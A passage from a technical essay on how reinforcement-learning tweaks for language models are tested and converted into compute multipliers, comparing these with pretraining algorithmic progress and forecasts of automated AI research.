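training runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 0.9 points, as in Tan and colleagues' small models, detecting a one-point gain takes 13 runs of the baseline and 13 of the tweak. Three runs of each would reliably reveal only gains above 2 points. Lin's interval for GRPO implies a σ of 5 points or more, at which a two-point gain would take at least 100 runs of each version.

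Lin's own method uses a record of earlier training rounds to decide what to keep and what to roll back. On a 3-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE, it raised the final pass rate from 4.9 to 9.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the gain of 0.4 to 8.9 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 11.8 to 13.8 percent, but the interval for the difference included zero. The gain may have vanished on the larger model, or it may have shrunk to 2 points, which the experiment was too small to confirm.

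A replication can also understate a method's gains through poor tuning, because the team running it usually knows the method less well than its inventors do and may use settings that suit the baseline. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY, a mixed-policy method, with only one seed and got 46.3 on math benchmarks, while its developers had reported 50.1. Their conclusion still holds because the corrected baseline also beats the developers' own figures, but it would not have held if the baseline had beaten only the rerun.

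A null result is convincing when its error margin excludes a gain large enough to matter. A finding of "no significant difference" after three runs doesn't rule out such a gain.

### Controls for a fair test

Hochlehnert and colleagues' recommendations cover the measurement. They ask for at least ten test runs on small benchmarks, sampling settings tuned separately for each model, enough room for complete answers, and a checker that recognizes equivalent answers. They also want researchers to publish their code, prompts and model outputs. The causes above call for several more controls:

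- Train the baseline and the tweak with several seeds each, and report every run, including those that collapse.
- Give both versions the same number of tuning attempts and the same compute. If the tweak adds work, such as extra rollouts, count it.
- Pick the winning version and the checkpoint rule before the final comparison, then use new seeds and problems that played no part in the choice.
- Reproduce the baseline's published score, preferably in a second training library. Limozin and colleagues found the DeepSpeed bug by comparing libraries.
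- Use at least two model families and some problems written after the models' release. A run with random rewards shows how much of the gain needs no information about correctness.
- Record how far the generation and training programs disagree, and repeat the comparison at higher precision if the gap is large.

Few teams can afford repeated seeds, tuning and long training runs on a large model. They can do the repeated seeds and tuning on a small model first, to check whether a tweak produces a real gain. They can then save the expensive runs for tweaks that still show a gain, and train both the baseline and the tweak well past the point where their learning curves bend.

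## How is a tweak converted into a compute multiplier?

The same gain in pass rate can take far more compute near the ceiling than early in a run. With ScaleRL's standard parameters and an assumed starting pass rate of 35 percent, the first 20 points take about 4,800 GPU-hours, while going from 58 to 60 percent takes about 6,200. A compute multiplier accounts for this by expressing a gain as a saving in compute. If a baseline needs 15,000 GPU-hours to reach 60 percent and a tweaked recipe needs 10,000, the tweak has a multiplier of 1.5 at that pass rate. The tweaked run's effective compute is then 1.5 times its physical compute.

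The idea of a compute multiplier predates reinforcement learning for reasoning. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), held performance fixed and compared how much training compute different methods needed to reach it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), extended this approach to improvements made after initial training, such as better prompts or teaching the model to use a web browser. They defined an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain as the additional training compute needed to improve performance by the same amount. Without running new experiments, they estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

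A fivefold gain in those estimates isn't comparable to a fivefold gain on Meta's curves. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more compute the original training would have needed, while a multiplier from Meta's curves covers only the reinforcement learning stage.

### Recipes with the same ceiling

Suppose two recipes start at the same pass rate and approach the same ceiling. The sigmoid curve gives the compute that each one needs to achieve a share s of the total gain, and dividing one by the other gives the multiplier M:

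$$
M(s)=\frac{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{\mathrm{base}}}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{\mathrm{tweak}}}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/B_{\mathrm{base}}-1/B_{\mathrm{tweak}}}
$$

The first factor compares the two midpoints and is the same throughout the run. The second depends on s unless the two recipes have the same steepness, B, so a tweak that changes B doesn't have a single multiplier.

In Meta's leave-one-out comparison of loss functions, for example, B is 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for *DAPO*'s loss, so the exponent is 1/1.77 − 1/2.01, or about 0.067. The table shows CISPO's multiplier if the midpoints are equal and how a 10 percent difference between them would change it.

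| Share of total gain | Equal C_mid | CISPO's C_mid 10% lower | CISPO's C_mid 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.24 |

With equal midpoints, CISPO is slower than *DAPO*'s loss during the first half of the gain and faster during the second. The same algorithm would therefore get a multiplier of 0.93 in a test that stopped at a quarter of the gain and 1.36 in a test that ran to 99 percent.

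Two of Meta's longer ScaleRL runs, one with 32,000-token answers and one with batches of 2,048 rollouts, have the same fitted ceiling but different midpoints. The run with longer answers has a higher B (1.89 against 1.70) but needs about 3 percent more compute to reach its midpoint. Its multiplier relative to the larger-batch run is therefore 0.85 at 10 percent of the gain, 0.97 at the midpoint, 1.10 at 90 percent and 1.27 at 99 percent. Because of the later midpoint, the multiplier reaches 1 at about 63 percent of the gain instead of at half.

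A developer with a fixed budget may prefer to ask how much compute the baseline would need to match a tweaked run of C GPU-hours. With equal midpoints and ceilings, the answer is

$$
M(C)=\left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right)^{B_{\mathrm{tweak}}/B_{\mathrm{base}}-1}
$$

For the CISPO comparison, a C_mid of 2,542 gives a multiplier of 1.10 at 5,000 GPU-hours and 1.28 at 16,000. Training with *DAPO*'s loss would take about 20,500 GPU-hours to match what CISPO reaches in 16,000.

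The larger multiplier corresponds to a smaller difference in performance. If the total gain is 26 points, CISPO leads by about 0.7 points at 5,000 GPU-hours and 0.3 points at 16,000. Near the ceiling, both curves are so flat that the slower recipe needs a lot of extra compute to close a tiny gap. A developer might reasonably decide that the last 0.3 points aren't worth the extra compute, even though the multiplier measured there is large.

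### How much error goes into a multiplier?

The flatness that inflates late multipliers also makes them very sensitive to errors in the fitted ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at a pass rate of 35 percent and have the same midpoint and a B of 2.01, but one has a ceiling of 60 percent and the other 62 percent. This difference is within the two-point margin Khatri and colleagues use to decide whether ceilings are distinguishable. The recipe with the higher ceiling has a multiplier of 1.08 at a pass rate of 48 percent, and 1.50 at 58.4 percent.

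A pass rate of 0.584 is 90 percent of the way from 0.35 to a shared ceiling of 0.61. At that pass rate, the difference in steepness (B) gave CISPO a multiplier of only 1.16. A difference in ceilings too small to detect could therefore produce a much larger multiplier than the measured difference in steepness, or cancel the effect of that difference. Refitting both curves with the same ceiling makes the slopes easier to compare, but it assumes that the ceilings are equal.

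B is also uncertain. It varied by as much as 0.52 across the tests with different numbers of rollouts per problem, although part of that came from fitting a separate ceiling to each run. Even so, a gap of 0.24 between two single runs is weak evidence for a multiplier of exactly 1.16. The comparison supports little more than the claim that the tweak makes learning somewhat faster late in training.

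Reading the multiplier directly from measured pass rates avoids some of these problems. If both runs exceed a 55 percent pass rate, a developer can interpolate between measurements to find how much compute each had used when it reached that rate, without estimating either ceiling. The runs still need to be repeated with different seeds, and the multiplier applies only to that pass rate.

### When no finite multiplier exists

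If the ceilings differ, the two recipes no longer achieve the same share of their gains at a given pass rate. The comparison has to fix the pass rate R instead:

$$
M(R)=\frac{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{\mathrm{base}}}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{\mathrm{tweak}}}\times
\frac{\left(\dfrac{R-R_0}{A_{\mathrm{base}}-R}\right)^{1/B_{\mathrm{base}}}}
{\left(\dfrac{R-R_0}{A_{\mathrm{tweak}}-R}\right)^{1/B_{\mathrm{tweak}}}}
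$$

Meta's precision fix raised the fitted ceiling of the first-round baseline from 0.52 to 0.61. For a target of 0.55, A_base − R is −0.03, so the formula has no solution. The baseline's curve never reaches 0.55, so the baseline cannot match the tweaked run with any amount of extra compute.

The multiplier grows without limit as the target approaches the lower ceiling. If the two recipes have equal midpoints and a B of 2, so that only their ceilings differ, the multiplier is the square root of (0.61 − R)/(0.52 − R), which is 1.5 at a pass rate of 45 percent, 2.3 at 50 percent and 9.5 at 51.9 percent. A paper could report any of these numbers for the same pair of curves, depending on the target.

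It may not matter here whether 0.52 was a true ceiling or the point at which an unstable run stalled, because more GPU-hours wouldn't take the same recipe to 0.55 in either case. The precision fix therefore has no finite multiplier, but that doesn't make it infinitely valuable, because a developer whose run has stalled can also try another remedy, such as CISPO, which raised the ceiling on its own. The fair comparison is with the recipe that reaches the target with the least compute, and Meta's leave-one-out run without the precision fix reached about the same ceiling as ScaleRL.

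A slower recipe with a higher ceiling produces even stranger results. The table compares ScaleRL's standard batch of 768 rollouts with one of 2,048, again assuming a starting pass rate of 35 percent.

| Target pass rate | GPU-hours with 768 rollouts | GPU-hours with 2,048 rollouts | Multiplier for the larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.0% | 4,800 | 16,900 | 0.28 |
| 60.0% | 13,600 | 29,900 | 0.45 |
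| 60.8% | 31,900 | 34,200 | 0.93 |
| 60.9% | 45,900 | 34,800 | 1.32 |
| 62.0% | Never | 44,200 | None |

The larger batch needs more than twice as much compute as the smaller one to reach 60 percent, but only the larger batch can reach 61 percent. That one-point difference is smaller than the margin of error in the ceilings. For a pair of curves like these, the amounts of compute needed to reach each target are more informative than their ratio.

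### Why multipliers can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a baseline needs 10,000 GPU-hours to reach a target, and a numerical fault wastes half of them. Tweak X removes the fault and reduces the GPU-hours needed to 5,000. Tweak Y works around the same fault and also reduces them to 5,000. Each has a multiplier of 2 on the baseline, but using both still needs 5,000 GPU-hours, so their combined multiplier is 2 instead of 4.

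The calculation works if the second multiplier comes from a recipe that already contains the first tweak. For a fixed target,

$$
\frac{C_{\mathrm{base}}}{C_{XY}}=\frac{C_{\mathrm{base}}}{C_X}\times\frac{C_X}{C_{XY}}
$$

In the example, this is 2 × 1. Multiplying published figures gives the wrong result because the figure for Y usually compares Y with the plain baseline, while the formula requires the effect of adding Y after X.

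Leave-one-out tests have the opposite problem. If X and Y fix the same fault, removing either one from the finished recipe changes nothing because the other still fixes it. Both tweaks then get a multiplier of 1, although together they halve the compute needed. Taking the geometric mean of each tweak's effect over the two possible orders gives each a multiplier of √2, about 1.41. The product is then correct, but adding either tweak to a real recipe wouldn't give a gain of 1.41.

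Meta's precision fix is an extreme case. For a target pass rate of 0.55, it has no finite multiplier on the baseline, but its multiplier could be close to 1 in ScaleRL, whose ceiling barely depends on it. Khatri and colleagues do think the smaller choices add up to a noticeable gain in efficiency. Comparing the finished recipe directly with the baseline, at a pass rate both can reach, would measure that gain.

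Tweaks can also interact by speeding up different parts of training, which makes their combined multiplier larger than the product of their separate ones. Meta used 64 GPUs to generate answers and 16 to update the model. Suppose one improvement doubles the speed of generation, so that 32 generators are enough, and another doubles the speed of updates, so that 8 trainers are enough. The first reduces the total from 80 GPUs to 48, a multiplier of 1.67. The second reduces it to 72, a multiplier of 1.11. The product is 1.85, but together they reduce the total to 40 GPUs, a multiplier of 2, because speeding up one part makes the other a larger share of the GPUs still needed.

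The compute multipliers of two tweaks can be multiplied together if one tweak reduces the number of updates, the other reduces the compute per update by a fixed factor, and neither changes the other's effect. A recipe that needs two thirds as many updates and three quarters of the compute per update needs half the total compute. Many pairs of algorithm tweaks don't meet these conditions, because a change to the loss can alter the length of answers and a change to scheduling can alter how old the rollouts are.

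### GPU-hours, samples and tokens

A multiplier also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Papers may plot performance against updates, rollouts, tokens or GPU-hours, and the same tweak can require fewer of one but more of another.

As Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, dynamic sampling uses more compute per batch because it replaces unanimous groups, but *DAPO* found that better sample efficiency offset the extra compute. If 44 percent of groups are unanimous, as Bay and Yearick estimate for Big-Math, filling a batch takes 1/(1 − 0.44), or about 1.8, times as many rollouts. A run that needs half as many updates as the baseline then has a multiplier of 2 in updates but only 1.12 in rollouts generated. If it needs two thirds as many updates, it generates more rollouts than the baseline.

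Counting rollouts treats a 500-token answer the same as a 10,000-token one. A length penalty that cuts the average answer from 8,000 tokens to 6,000 without changing the learning curve saves no rollouts, but its multiplier in tokens is 1.33. The saving in GPU-hours could be smaller. Under conventional scheduling, the GPUs wait for the longest answer in the batch, so the batch may take just as long if the penalty shortens only typical answers.

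PipelineRL has the opposite effect, since it reduces idle time without necessarily reducing the number of rollouts or tokens. Interconnects compares the fourfold gain in throughput to getting the result of an experiment in one day instead of four. A plot against rollouts would not show that gain. But a team whose software already streams answers won't get it again.

A count of arithmetic operations can understate how much GPU time generation takes. For a model with N parameters, Wolfe gives the standard approximation that processing a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N in total. Generating a token and then training on it would therefore take about 8N, a quarter of it for generation. In Meta's setup, however, generation used 80 percent of the GPU-hours. Generation produces each answer one token at a time, which makes poor use of hardware designed to do many calculations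 at once.

Suppose half of the groups are unanimous and the trainers skip them, with no effect on learning. Operations per generated token fall from 8N to 5N, a multiplier of 1.6. But skipping these groups reduces the load only on the 16 trainers. If 8 are now enough, the total falls from 80 GPUs to 72, and the multiplier in GPU-hours is only 1.11. A tweak that avoided generating those groups would save far more.

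Measuring training in updates instead of GPU-hours can reverse a comparison. The 100,000 GPU-hour run, which used a larger batch, made 7,400 updates, or one per 13.5 GPU-hours, while most of Meta's smaller runs made one per 1.5 GPU-hours. If these rates held throughout, the larger batch made half its gain after about 800 updates and the standard batch after about 1,700. The larger batch would look twice as fast on a plot against updates, even though it took more than four times as many GPU-hours to make half its gain.

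For a developer paying for the hardware, GPU-hours are usually the most useful measure, but they depend on the hardware and software. Rollouts matter more when each attempt is expensive to run or check, as with a long programming task. A multiplier measured in rollouts may also be easier to compare across companies, because it doesn't depend on how efficiently each one uses its GPUs.

### How much of the total budget can a tweak save?

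Even an accurate multiplier in GPU-hours applies only to the reinforcement learning stage. Let f be that stage's compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. If a tweak has multiplier M, the share of the combined budget that it saves is

$$
\frac{f}{1+f}\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)
$$

DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Doubling the efficiency of reinforcement learning would have saved 50,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 percent of the total for both stages. If the two stages had used equal compute, the saving would have been 25 percent of the total.

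| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Saving if its efficiency doubles | Saving if it becomes free | Multiplier on the combined budget if efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 1.02 |
| 37.5% | 13.6% | 27.3% | 1.16 |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 1.33 |

R1-Zero's figure is a poor guide to models that rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The middle row shows what a tenfold increase would do to R1-Zero's ratio if pretraining compute stayed the same. The growth figures don't give the actual share for o3 or Grok 4, which also depends on pretraining compute.

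The compute used to find a tweak counts against these savings. Meta's study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Doubling the efficiency of eight runs the size of R1-Zero would save that many hours, but it would take more than eight runs to make up for the study's compute because Meta used newer GPUs that do more work per hour. A developer that trains many models, or uses far more reinforcement learning in each, can make up for it much sooner. Other developers can use the published result without running the study themselves.

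The formula limits how much compute a developer can save while keeping the result the same, but not how much a better result is worth. A developer could instead use the 50,000 GPU-hours for more reinforcement learning, though this improves the result little if the run is already close to its ceiling, as in the second half of Meta's longest run.

A tweak that raises the ceiling can save more compute than the entire reinforcement learning stage uses. If the alternative is to pretrain a larger model, the tweak saves pretraining compute, which the formula leaves out. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain is based on this comparison, which is why an enhancement can be equivalent to more than five times the original training compute even though fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of it.

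Measuring a tweak's value in pretraining compute also gives a finite value to some tweaks that have no finite multiplier within reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model with a ceiling of 0.52 can't reach 0.55 through longer training with the same recipe, but a larger model using that recipe might. To calculate the tweak's value, one would have to train models with different amounts of pretraining compute, apply the old recipe to each and find the smallest amount that matches the tweaked 8-billion-parameter model. Meta's run on Scout doesn't provide that figure, because Scout differs from the smaller model in more than pretraining compute and Khatri and colleagues trained it with ScaleRL, not the old recipe.

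## Can published tweaks be counted as algorithmic progress?

Forecasters often estimate growth in effective compute by multiplying growth in physical compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that pretraining methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. These figures imply that effective compute grew almost 12-fold a year.

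Published tweaks could be used to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency adds to effective compute in reinforcement learning, but the estimate depends on how many of the gains are real and independent. Suppose ten tweaks appear in a year, each with a compute multiplier of 1.1. Multiplying all ten gives a 2.6-fold gain, but if only two are real and independent, the gain is 1.2-fold. If each rate held for three years, the two forecasts of effective compute would differ by a factor of about ten.

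### Arguments over adding up gains

The larger forecast is doubtful because selective publication and overlap between tweaks usually make the total too high, while a change of scale can make it too high or too low.

Small gains do accumulate, however. Twenty independent tweaks that each save 5 percent of compute would give a combined multiplier of about 2.7, but Meta's leave-one-out runs would not have detected any of them. On ScaleRL's curve, with a starting pass rate of 35 percent, a compute multiplier of 1.05 raises the pass rate at a given budget by at most about 0.6 points, which is well within the study's error margin.

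A gain in efficiency also saves compute for any developer who stops before the ceiling. A tweak that keeps a run from breaking down may have no meaningful multiplier, but it lets the developer use compute that would otherwise have been wasted. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the pretraining changes they tested likewise saved little compute but made training more reliable.

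Laboratories also keep many of their best methods private, so a sum of published gains could underestimate progress at the leading developers. These missing gains would offset the exaggeration in published ones only by luck, so the sum is still unreliable. The argument that small gains accumulate is stronger, but it supports testing a whole new recipe against an old one, not multiplying published gains.

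### Speedups that shrank

Pretraining is a useful test of this kind of inference because researchers have checked its published speedups at several model sizes. Many of these speedups come from new optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a model's parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer, with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times. These claims shouldn't be multiplied together, which would give a speedup of more than 1,000 times, because a run normally uses only one optimizer. Many reinforcement learning tweaks are also alternatives to one another. For example, a run can't use both GSPO's clipping rule and CISPO's.

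Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the usual 20 tokens of training text per parameter. For models up to 0.5 billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. They extrapolated from those results to choose settings for the largest model. The best speedup over the tuned AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest.

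Much of the difference from the published claims came from weak baselines. Several papers used AdamW settings copied from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. So an optimizer claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW could have been no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

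The speedups are also measured in tokens rather than compute. The fastest optimizers do more computation per update, though good software can keep the extra computation below 10 percent. If an optimizer needs 5 percent more computation, a 1.1x speedup in tokens becomes a speedup of about 1.05x in compute.

Comparing the optimizers before training ended could also have picked the wrong winner, because their loss curves sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell towards the end. The optimizer Muon did best with smaller amounts of training text, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times the usual amount.

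The tests stopped at 1.2 billion parameters, so these results don't show that the advantage disappears on larger models. Moonshot AI trained its much larger Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. Another group's comparison ranked Muon below two optimizers that refine AdamW, a ranking Wen and colleagues attribute largely to smaller batches. An optimizer's multiplier therefore depends on model size, amount of data and batch size, which also affect reinforcement learning.

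### Gains that grew

Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a change in architecture. To explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, they first removed individual improvements from a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Most, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order, improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2.

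Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, overlap removed about a third of the predicted gain. It removed a much larger share for improvements made after the Transformer's invention in 2017, which are the closest counterpart to reinforcement learning tweaks. For these, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the study, gives a predicted gain of 3.5-fold and an actual gain of 1.3-fold.

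Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. They therefore asked whether some gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs, an older architecture, with up to about 20 million. For each architecture they fitted

$$
L=1.9+\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}
$$

where L is the prediction error and C is the number of operations used in training. A is 86.2 and α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which an LSTM's compute must exceed the Transformer's:

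$$
M(C)=\left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067}C^{\,0.093/0.067-1}
$$

The exponent of C is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. For a Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, α is 0.089, so by the same calculation the combined advantage of those improvements grows by only about 11 percent per tenfold increase in compute.

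Extended to 2023's compute budgets, the fits imply a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better division of compute between larger models and more training text. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from small experiments over several powers of ten. Changing the gap between the two values of α by 25 percent moves the total from 485 to almost 36,000, even if the curve must still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. The two changes account for most of the gain in either case.

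Gundlach and colleagues also show that algorithms can appear to progress when nobody has invented anything. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same algorithm. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs because compute keeps growing, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, which means no progress. Forethought disputes the constant factor of 2, citing studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, but the problem of choosing a baseline remains.

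Reinforcement learning has the same problem. If CISPO and *DAPO*'s loss have equal midpoints and ceilings, CISPO's multiplier rises with the length of the run. A developer who used CISPO in longer runs each year would therefore measure a growing advantage without changing the algorithm.

### Where the comparison with pretraining fails

These numbers can't be used to discount gains from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues increase model size and the amount of text along with compute, and the error keeps falling. Meta's curves show one model's performance on a fixed set of problems, and they level off. A pretraining multiplier may therefore change with scale but usually exists, while a reinforcement learning tweak that raises the ceiling may have no finite multiplier.

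This difference also limits one piece of evidence that reinforcement learning gains depend on scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, cites Khatri and colleagues' comparison of recipes as an example of this dependence. That comparison shows how recipes diverge as a run gets longer, but not whether the differences grow or shrink on a larger model.

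Different optimizers can be used to pretrain models on the same text, but a reinforcement learning tweak can change the length and variety of the answers that the model learns from, and therefore the compute needed for the next update. Many of the largest gains also depended on how close the baseline was to failing.

Larger models may even benefit more from a tweak. Tan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from the same proportional increase in compute, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues' results on optimizers would suggest. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. But it knows of no study that measures the compute multiplier for reinforcement learning across a range of budgets.

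### Measuring whole models

Researchers can avoid adding up tweaks by comparing finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model one capability score, S. They then assumed that

$$
S=k\ln F+b
$$

where F is training compute and k measures how much capability rises with it. Whatever compute doesn't explain goes into b, which stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With their average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

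The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Using Llama 2 alone gives an annual factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. Ho and colleagues assume that k never changes, because they lack the data to test whether gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is wrong for at least some major changes.

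*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) uses a simpler method. It takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through their compute over time. Repeating this for different scores gives a median improvement of 16× per year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgment, gives about 60× per year.

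In the longer version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimates for individual scores range from about 2× to about 30,000× per year. A commenter suspected that the overall estimate was high because of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which both used a lot of compute for their ability. Removing them lowered the average to 44× but left the median at 16×, so they don't explain the result.

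MIRI's figure measures how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, partly through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an older model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. That saving depends on someone having already trained the larger model, so it is little evidence of how fast the best models improve. Ho and colleagues try to exclude distilled models from their main estimate.

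| Source | Yearly efficiency gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Known pretraining improvements from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated from small experiments |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times, range 1 to 50 | Progress in the most capable models that compute doesn't explain |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Fall in the compute needed to match earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |
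| Epoch AI | 10 times, range 2 to 50 | The author's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning |

None of these figures isolates algorithm tweaks. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by separating improvements in models between 2019 and 2025 from improvements in text datasets. Better data accounted for more of the progress, but they say it would be naive to conclude that work on the models was much less important.

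Compute figures for finished models also leave out much of the compute used for reinforcement learning, because developers rarely publish that amount. If a developer uses ten times as much reinforcement learning with the same algorithm, the model improves but its recorded compute barely changes, so the improvement looks like algorithmic progress. An estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, based on finished models, therefore doesn't confirm that published tweaks add up to a similar gain.

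### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

The value of a given compute multiplier depends on how much extra compute improves the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even large increases in reinforcement learning compute produce modest gains. Using OpenAI's published charts, he finds that 10,000 times as much training compute improves results as much as letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer. If this pattern holds generally, matching the gain from N times as much answering compute takes N² times as much training compute.

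His evidence comes mainly from AIME. In the essay version, *How well does RL scale*, he reports that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score of OpenAI's o1 model from about 33 to 66 percent. In a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent. In both cases, the score rose roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase.

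At that rate, a tweak with a multiplier of M adds about 15 log₁₀ M points. A multiplier of 2 adds 4.5 points, and CISPO's multiplier of 1.16, measured at 90 percent of the gain, adds about 1. Better algorithms would have to double efficiency more than 13 times to replace another 10,000-fold increase entirely.

Ord grants that developers could afford the early increases because they started with so little reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's could have grown tenfold and still cost less than its pretraining, but a 10,000-fold increase would have cost 375 times as much as pretraining. He concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive.

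The o1 and o3 chart plots physical compute, so its trend already includes any improvements OpenAI made to its algorithm between the two models. Better algorithms could still change the trend, but they would have to improve faster than they did then.

A better objection is that the trend comes from one developer and one small benchmark, and that its slope isn't fixed. ScaleRL needs only about ten times as much compute to go from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain, after which more compute adds almost nothing. Progress over a 10,000-fold increase in compute probably needs new problems or better starting models along the way, and these could improve faster or slower than they did between o1 and o3. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

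Reinforcement learning can also be valuable even if it scales poorly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have achieved. Ord's argument is about how much compute the next gain requires. If he is right, efficiency tweaks are more valuable to developers who can't afford another tenfold increase.

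### Automated research without more compute

The reliability of small tests also matters for forecasts of a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI software without any increase in compute. These forecasts depend on a number r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and making the software twice as efficient doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, but the work goes 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Progress accelerates if r is 1.2, because each doubling takes 13 percent less time, and slows if r is 0.8, because each takes 15 percent more. Epoch AI reports that some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

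Two corrections to estimates of r nearly cancel out. Some estimates assume that software improves 3-fold a year, and replacing this with Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold would roughly double r. But those estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from using more compute. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought calculates that pretraining efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Correcting for this would cut r almost in half.

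The fixed-compute figure may be too optimistic, because nearly all of that gain came from one discovery, the Transformer. Forethought also argues that it may be too pessimistic, because larger compute budgets might make new kinds of algorithms useful. An explosion that began after another large increase in compute could then find improvements that researchers can't detect today.

The skeptics' case is stronger if small experiments are unreliable. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If only large runs can show whether an idea works, the number of chips limits progress, however many researchers there are. In a year, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs can complete about 5,500 runs the size of Meta's leave-one-out tests, or fewer than 900 runs of 100,000 GPU-hours each. Forethought's *How quick and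 big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which a company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labor but could still complete only the same number of runs.

However, small tests don't have to be fully reliable to save compute. Suppose 5 percent of proposed tweaks help at scale, and a small test passes 80 percent of these and 20 percent of the rest. About one in six of the tweaks that pass will help at scale, so researchers need about six large runs to find one, compared with 20 if they skip the small tests. If better baselines and more seeds mean that only 5 percent of the unhelpful tweaks pass, researchers need two or three large runs. Automated researchers could do this work cheaply, which would let them learn more from the same chips.

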